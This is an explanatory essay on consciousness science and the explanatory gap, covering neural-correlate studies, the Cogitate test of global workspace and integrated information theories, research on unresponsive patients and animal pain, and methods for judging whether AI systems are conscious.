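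### Whether the gap is the reason

Experience would be worth studying even if there were no explanatory gap. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. It mattered a great deal whether the doctors were right, and it would have mattered just as much if pain were as easy to derive from physics as temperature.

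A derivation would have made the doctors' question easier. Someone who could deduce experience from physics could examine a lobster's nervous system and work out whether boiling hurts it. Without a derivation, researchers have to argue from a creature's resemblance to humans, and as Levine's alien example shows, that resemblance may settle little. The gap therefore makes it harder to find out who suffers, though it is not what makes suffering important. Kent gives a probability of 0.15 that new laws will be discovered that would allow a "consciousness meter", which he thinks would revolutionise policy and ethics. The question also arises for machines, and *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) discusses whether people should treat AI systems as conscious.

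The gap is also a theoretical reason to study the question. If experience is real and a complete physics does not imply it, we are wrong either about what the world contains or about how our concepts work. That would be worth knowing even if no experience were ever unpleasant. Someone who cares only about practical results can reasonably give this reason little weight, since the surgeon needs to know whether the baby is in pain, not whether pain is identical to a brain state.

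### Philosophical work and scientific work

The argument from the gap mainly supports philosophical work. No scanner will show whether the concept of experience is a concept of functions, or whether everything conceivable is possible. Answering these questions takes thought, which costs little compared with most science. A critic can reply that the work is slow, since the share of philosophers who think zombies are possible barely changed between 2009 and 2020. But the arguments have changed. Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts, for instance, now have to answer the dilemma Chalmers published in 2006.

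The case for scientific work on consciousness hardly depends on the gap. Dualists need experiments to find out which physical states their laws should mention. Physicalists who accept a gap only in our knowledge need them too, since they can't derive their bridging statements from physics either. Illusionists need experiments to find out what makes people believe in felt qualities.

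## What research can find out without a derivation

Anaesthetists needed no derivation to learn from their patients which brain states come without experience. Researchers can study particular experiences, such as seeing a face, in the same way. They have learned a good deal, though less than some of them expected.

### The search for neural correlates

Francis Crick and Christof Koch did much to start this work in 1990, when they proposed that nerve cells firing in rhythm underlie consciousness. The rhythm interested them partly because it seemed to accompany awareness in smell as well as in vision. Chalmers doubted that binding, the combining of separate pieces of information, was what connected the rhythm to consciousness, since the brain may also bind information that never becomes conscious. Other researchers later recorded similar rhythms in people under anaesthesia, and Koch dropped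 the hypothesis.

Researchers still look for the neural correlate of an experience, usually defined as the smallest set of brain mechanisms that is enough for a person to have it. The word "smallest" excludes things like a beating heart and a supply of oxygen, which accompany every human experience but don't explain why someone sees a face rather than a house.

The usual method is a contrast experiment, which keeps the stimulus the same while the experience changes. In the 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues showed monkeys a different picture in each eye. People in this situation see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although nothing on the screens changes. Monkeys trained to pull a lever for whichever picture they saw reported the same alternation. About one in five of the cells recorded in the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes changed their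 firing along with the monkey's reports, compared with about nine in ten in the temporal lobe, which processes the signals later. So the cells in the temporal lobe are better candidates for the correlate of seeing a picture.

They are still only candidates, because some cells may change because they help produce the experience, and others because the monkey is about to pull a lever. Researchers have since designed experiments in which people don't have to report anything at the time, but the researchers still need some reason to think those people saw the picture.

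Reports can mislead too. About half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a well-known film miss a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers often assume that people in such cases had no experience of what they missed. Nartker (2025) found that people in these experiments tend to say they noticed nothing when they are unsure, although as a group they remain sensitive to what they failed to report. Some of them may have had a faint experience. If so, researchers who compare "noticed" with "not noticed" are sometimes comparing strong experiences with weak ones.

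### The wager and the test behind it

In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded at a conference in New York in June 2023 and handed over the wine. According to *Inside the big bet on consciousness* in Nautilus, the concession followed a long experimental comparison of two leading theories.

Koch and Chalmers bet only on whether a correlate of consciousness would be found, so even if Koch had won, they could still have disagreed about why the correlate comes with experience.

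One of the two theories was the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory. Dehaene holds that information becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, which he calls ignition, broadcasts it across the brain. He gives a special role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

The other was integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first outlined in 2004. Tononi measures how much more a system's parts determine what it does when taken together than when taken separately. For example, if two lamps each copy what the other was doing one second earlier, someone who knows whether each lamp is on now also knows what both will be doing in a second, which is two bits of information. But knowing the state of only one lamp doesn't help predict what that lamp will do next, so the parts taken separately give zero bits. On a simple early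 version of the measure, the pair has two bits of integrated information. If each lamp kept its own state instead, the pair would still give two bits, but so would the separate lamps, and the integrated information would be zero. The current measure, called phi, is much more complicated, and nobody can calculate it for a human brain. For anatomical reasons, Tononi and his colleagues expect the system with the most phi to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

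*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers. The group agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

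The 256 participants did the same task, and the researchers recorded each person's brain activity in one of three ways. MRI scanners tracked blood flow in 120 people, and another type of scanner measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients whose surgeons had already placed electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two rare targets, such as a certain face and a certain object, so the letters in that block were irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers separate activity that goes with seeing something from activity that goes with using it for the task.

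### What the Cogitate researchers found

The researchers first asked which parts of the brain carry information about what a person is seeing. They trained a computer program to identify from the electrode recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Guessing would be right half the time. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time with recordings from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent of the time with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which fitted both theories. But it could identify which way a face was turned only with recordings from the back of the brain. The participants could presumably see this too, so the result is some evidence against the view that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything people experience.

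Dehaene's theory also predicts that the prefrontal cortex will ignite when a picture appears, go quiet, and ignite again when the picture disappears and the experience changes. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when pictures appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. Tononi's theory implies that areas at the back of the brain should stay active for as long as the person sees the picture. Twenty-five of the 657 electrodes there did, which was enough to pass the agreed test. The pass was modest, since only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded specially to faces kept responding throughout, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

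The last prediction concerned connections between brain areas. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as an experience lasts. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted, and regard this as the most direct challenge to the theory. On the agreed measure, they also found no sign of the links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas that workspace theorists expected, though they did find brief ones in a further analysis with a different measure. But only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the test was a poor comparison of the two theories.

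The consortium declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results to show that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the same data. Both interpretations are possible because the experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain. It did not test whether consciousness is broadcasting or integrated information, which the researchers say is difficult to test directly. A workspace theorist can move the workspace to different brain areas and keep the rest of the theory.

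That makes the results less decisive than the number of failed predictions suggests, but they are still useful. Before the experiment, researchers could easily dismiss a negative result by blaming the recording method. Here, the prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when pictures appeared, and the same analysis found responses elsewhere in the brain when the pictures disappeared, so weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst in the prefrontal cortex.

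### Whether integrated information theory is science

Some researchers thought that press coverage of the first results made integrated information theory look better supported than it was. On 15 September 2023 they posted a letter, signed by 124 scholars, calling the theory pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. In their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they said that even plants may be conscious on some interpretations of the theory. They said they would call it pseudoscience until researchers could test the theory as a whole, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that other theories share.

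The critics set out their case in more detail in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025). Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons in the dispute in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. The theory is not a fringe view among specialists. In a survey at the field's main conference, reported in Nautilus, nearly half of the respondents called it definitely or probably promising.

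The critics are right that the Cogitate experiment left integrated information theory's central claim untested, but it left the workspace theory's untested too. Tononi's conclusion about plants is surprising, but that doesn't make it unscientific. Any general theory of which things have experience will reach conclusions about systems that can't report whether they do. Tononi's critics have noticed this problem mainly because he says openly which systems he means. A workspace theorist who claimed that plants have no experience would find that just as hard to prove.

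The two theories also have different aims. As *Illuminating consciousness* explains, the workspace theory is mainly about how information becomes available for report, while integrated information theory addresses the hard problem by proposing that consciousness is identical to integrated information. Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and asks what a physical system would need to have corresponding features. He did not derive the identity from physics.

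### Newer tests and doubts

Researchers have planned two tests that may give clearer answers. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can record individual nerve cells across many brain areas, which Ferrante and colleagues could not do.

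The other test comes closer to what is distinctive about Tononi's theory. Each eye has a blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light-sensitive cells, but people don't notice a hole in what they see. Tononi holds that the way space looks depends on how brain cells are connected, even when those cells aren't firing. If so, space should look slightly warped near the blind spot, where the connections are different. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* sets out an experiment to check this. If the experiment finds no warping, it will be hard to save the theory by saying that consciousness is in a different part of the brain.

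Two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, think grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful and that the field would do better without them (*Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, *Neuron*, October 2026). *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) also describes the science as being at an impasse, but attributes it to a shared assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, researchers have been looking for the correlate of the wrong thing.

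### The "real problem"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth recommends working on what he calls the real problem of consciousness, which is to explain, predict and control the particular properties of experiences by linking them to mechanisms in the brain and body. Researchers who do this can assume that people have experiences and ask why an experience has one character and not another.

People normally experience their own hand as part of them. Seth and his colleagues suspected that this feeling depends partly on signals from inside the body. In 2013 they showed volunteers a virtual hand that changed colour either in or out of time with the volunteer's own heartbeat. People were more inclined to feel that the hand was theirs when the timing matched. The researchers had predicted a change in experience and produced it by changing something physical.

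This is an explanation in the ordinary sense, and a useful one, since some patients with brain injuries insist that their own arm belongs to someone else. But it explains a change in experience by assuming that the brain process comes with experience at all. Seth hopes that as such explanations accumulate, the hard problem will seem less pressing, as the mystery of life did. His programme does not depend on this hope, since a dualist could run the same experiment and describe the result as part of a psychophysical law.

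### Mapping the structure of colour

Other researchers focus on the relations between experiences, such as how similar two colours look. Kleiner credits the philosopher Moritz Schlick with the idea that people can communicate the form of their experience, even if not its content.

In 2009, Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger looked for brain areas that respond similarly to colours that look alike. They scanned people's brains while showing them colours from around the colour wheel. A program could work out the colour from activity in several visual areas, and it did best with the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most of the signals from the eyes. But colours that look alike produced similar activity in V4, an area further along, and not in the primary visual cortex. So an area can carry plenty of information about colour without being organised in the way that people experience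 colour. V4 looks like a better place to search for the correlate of colour experience, although similarity alone can't show that anything there is experienced.

Researchers can also compare the relations among different people's experiences. Suppose two people each have three experiences that are all equally different from one another. There are six ways to pair one person's experiences with the other's, and all six preserve these relations, so the relations can't be used to work out which pairing is right. Now suppose that for each person the first experience differs from the second by one unit, the second from the third by two, and the first from the third by three. Only one of the six pairings preserves these distances. The less symmetrical the structure, the fewer ways there are to swap experiences without anyone noticing.

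Genji Kawakita and colleagues collected people's judgements of how similar 93 colours were to one another. A computer then tried to match the colours between groups of people using only the pattern of judgements, without being told which colour was which. It could match the colours of two groups with ordinary colour vision, but it could not match theirs with those of colour-blind people. This counts against the simplest version of inverted experience, in which someone's red and green are swapped and nothing else changes.

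Knowing the pattern of relations among a person's colour experiences doesn't rule out someone with the same pattern but different colour experiences, or none. To rule that out, we would have to know that an experience is nothing more than its place in the pattern. Kleiner argues that the aspects of experience we can't match between people create an explanatory gap of their own, because scientists can't include in a theory something they have no shared way of referring to.

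### Patients who cannot respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness since a traffic accident five months earlier. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Each request activated the same brain areas as it did in healthy volunteers.

In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* how often this happens. They used brain scans, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, or both to test 241 patients with severe brain injuries who showed no visible response to spoken commands. In 60 of them, or 25 per cent, brain activity showed a response to this type of instruction. Of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43, or 38 per cent, showed a response on the same tests. The tests therefore miss most patients who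 can follow instructions, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

The conclusion that the 60 patients have experience rests on two assumptions. The first is that their brain activity shows them following an instruction and not just reacting to a word such as "tennis". In Owen's experiment, the activity lasted about 30 seconds, until the researchers asked the patient to rest, which makes an automatic reaction unlikely. The second is that a human being who can follow such an instruction is conscious. Nobody can derive this from the scan, and a zombie would produce the same one. But people who deliberately imagine playing tennis for half a minute can normally report afterwards that they experienced it, and the patients have human brains, even if damaged ones. It would be wrong to withhold conversation or pain relief from them because of the explanatory gap.

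Owen's method also didn't need a grand theory, which may help explain his impatience with such theories. A theory would be more useful for patients who are deaf, have lost the ability to understand speech, or are too young to have developed it. Doctors need a sign of experience in these patients that doesn't depend on instructions, and the two theories that the Cogitate researchers tested imply different places to look for it.

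### Animals

The inference becomes less secure as the brain becomes less like a human one. Kleiner points out that every experiment on consciousness begins with a choice of which organisms to count as having experiences. The experiment can't justify that choice, because researchers make it before collecting any data. The choice was easy for Logothetis's monkeys, because they have eyes and visual areas much like ours and reported the same alternation as people do.

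It is harder to tell whether hermit crabs feel pain. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave small electric shocks to crabs inside their shells and found in 2009 that the crabs were more likely to leave a shell of a type they liked less. The crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell, so this was more than a reflex. The British government included crabs and lobsters in its animal welfare law in 2022, based on evidence like this. Such behaviour justifies caution, and probably a law. But it is also part of the causal role of pain, which is filled in Levine's alien with the D-valves as well as in us. Someone who thinks that pain requires a cortex can accept these findings and still deny that the crabs felt anything.

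### Machines

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, think that progress in artificial intelligence has made it more urgent to understand the physical basis of consciousness. The two usual sources of evidence, brain organisation and what subjects say about their feelings, are both unreliable for machines. Machines are organised differently from brains, and many have learned from human writing, so they would talk about feelings whether or not they had any.

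Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, propose a way to assess them. They set aside the hard problem, which they take to be what consciousness fundamentally is, and work on what they call the mapping problem, which is which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They argue that physicalists, dualists who believe in psychophysical laws, panpsychists and illusionists can all work on it together. Seth, one of the co-authors, works on much the same question, which he calls the real problem.

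They then distinguish five levels for describing a system: its outward behaviour, its computations, the physical causes inside it, its organisation as a living body, and its dealings with its surroundings. At each level they collect signs of consciousness. Someone using the method decides how likely each level is to be the one that matters, then uses those likelihoods as weights to average the probabilities of consciousness from all the levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model has a 0.9 chance of being conscious if computation is what matters and a 0.02 chance if having a living body is. A person who thinks these two levels are equally likely to be the one that matters gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.46. A person who gives computation only a 0.1 chance, and the living body the rest, gets about 0.11 from the same evidence.

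This happens in their own examples. A human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00. A fly scores highly because the evidence about it comes from its body and its movements. Current language models score anywhere from less than 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assessor's reading of the evidence and preferred levels. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and are not a measured range.

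The method assumes that there is a regular link between a system's organisation and its experience, and that people can discover it. This excludes McGinn's view that the link is beyond human understanding, and views on which experience has no effects. Chandaria and colleagues call the assumption undemanding, but discovering the link is difficult. All five levels are present together in a healthy, waking person, so the fact that people are conscious doesn't show which level is responsible. Experiments can separate some of them. Under anaesthesia the body goes on living while experience stops, so a living body is not enough for experience. But no experiment on people can show whether a living body is necessary, because every person has one. This is the most important question for machine consciousness, and setting aside the hard problem doesn't make it easier to answer.

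Without a derivation, researchers have relied on other considerations to judge whether AI is conscious. Fleming discusses a 2026 article in *Nature* in which Seth, Ned Block and Tononi conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. He objects that they define intelligence as performing functions, so any ability a cognitive scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence and not as a sign of consciousness. The definition resembles Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems. If it is right, no test of what a machine can do will show by itself whether the machine is conscious. The same is true of tests on people, but we accept their abilities as evidence of consciousness because, in our own case, those abilities go with experience.

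In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) are more definite. They hold that experience is the basic reality and that a living, self-maintaining body is its necessary physical sign, so a machine can at best imitate a conscious being. They accept that data alone cannot decide between this view and physicalism, and argue for their own view on grounds of coherence and simplicity. Physicalists also appeal to simplicity, so this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already find experience a more natural starting point than matter.

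### Results that would bear on the gap

Most of the results researchers hope for would not help settle the dispute about the explanatory gap. If Whittenberger's imaginary brainscope found the exact pattern of brain activity that accompanies the smell of coffee, physicalists, dualists and illusionists could all accept the finding. They can all accept the Cogitate results too, and could have done so even if one theory had passed every test.

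Some findings would favor one view of consciousness over others. If physicists found that particles in a living brain departed from the laws they obey elsewhere, in ways that depended on what the person was experiencing, that would be strong evidence that experience is something additional with its own effects. Solving Chalmers's meta-problem, by finding the mechanism that makes people think experience can't be physical, would give illusionists the explanation they now lack. Their case would be stronger still if the same mechanism also produced this conviction in cases where there was clearly nothing for it to be right about, though it is hard to say what those cases would be.

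Results about structure could also matter. Suppose the pattern of similarities among colours turned out to be so irregular that there was only one way to match one person's colours with another's. The brain process for red would then fit only one place in the pattern. Levine's question about why that process goes with the look of red, and not of green, would lose much of its force, although the hard problem would remain.

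The most direct test would be a real Mary, a scientist who has never seen colours, knows as much as anyone about colour vision, and then receives treatment that gives her working cones. Shown a whole colour chart, she might name many of the colours by their relations to one another, but that would show only that she had learned those relations. If she could look at a single red patch, with no other colours around and no scanner to consult, and recognise it as the look she had already worked out, that would be strong evidence against the view that no one can deduce experience from physical facts. If she couldn't, Dennett could say that she didn't know enough physics yet, while dualists, and physicalists who attribute the explanatory gap to our concepts, would say that they had expected it.
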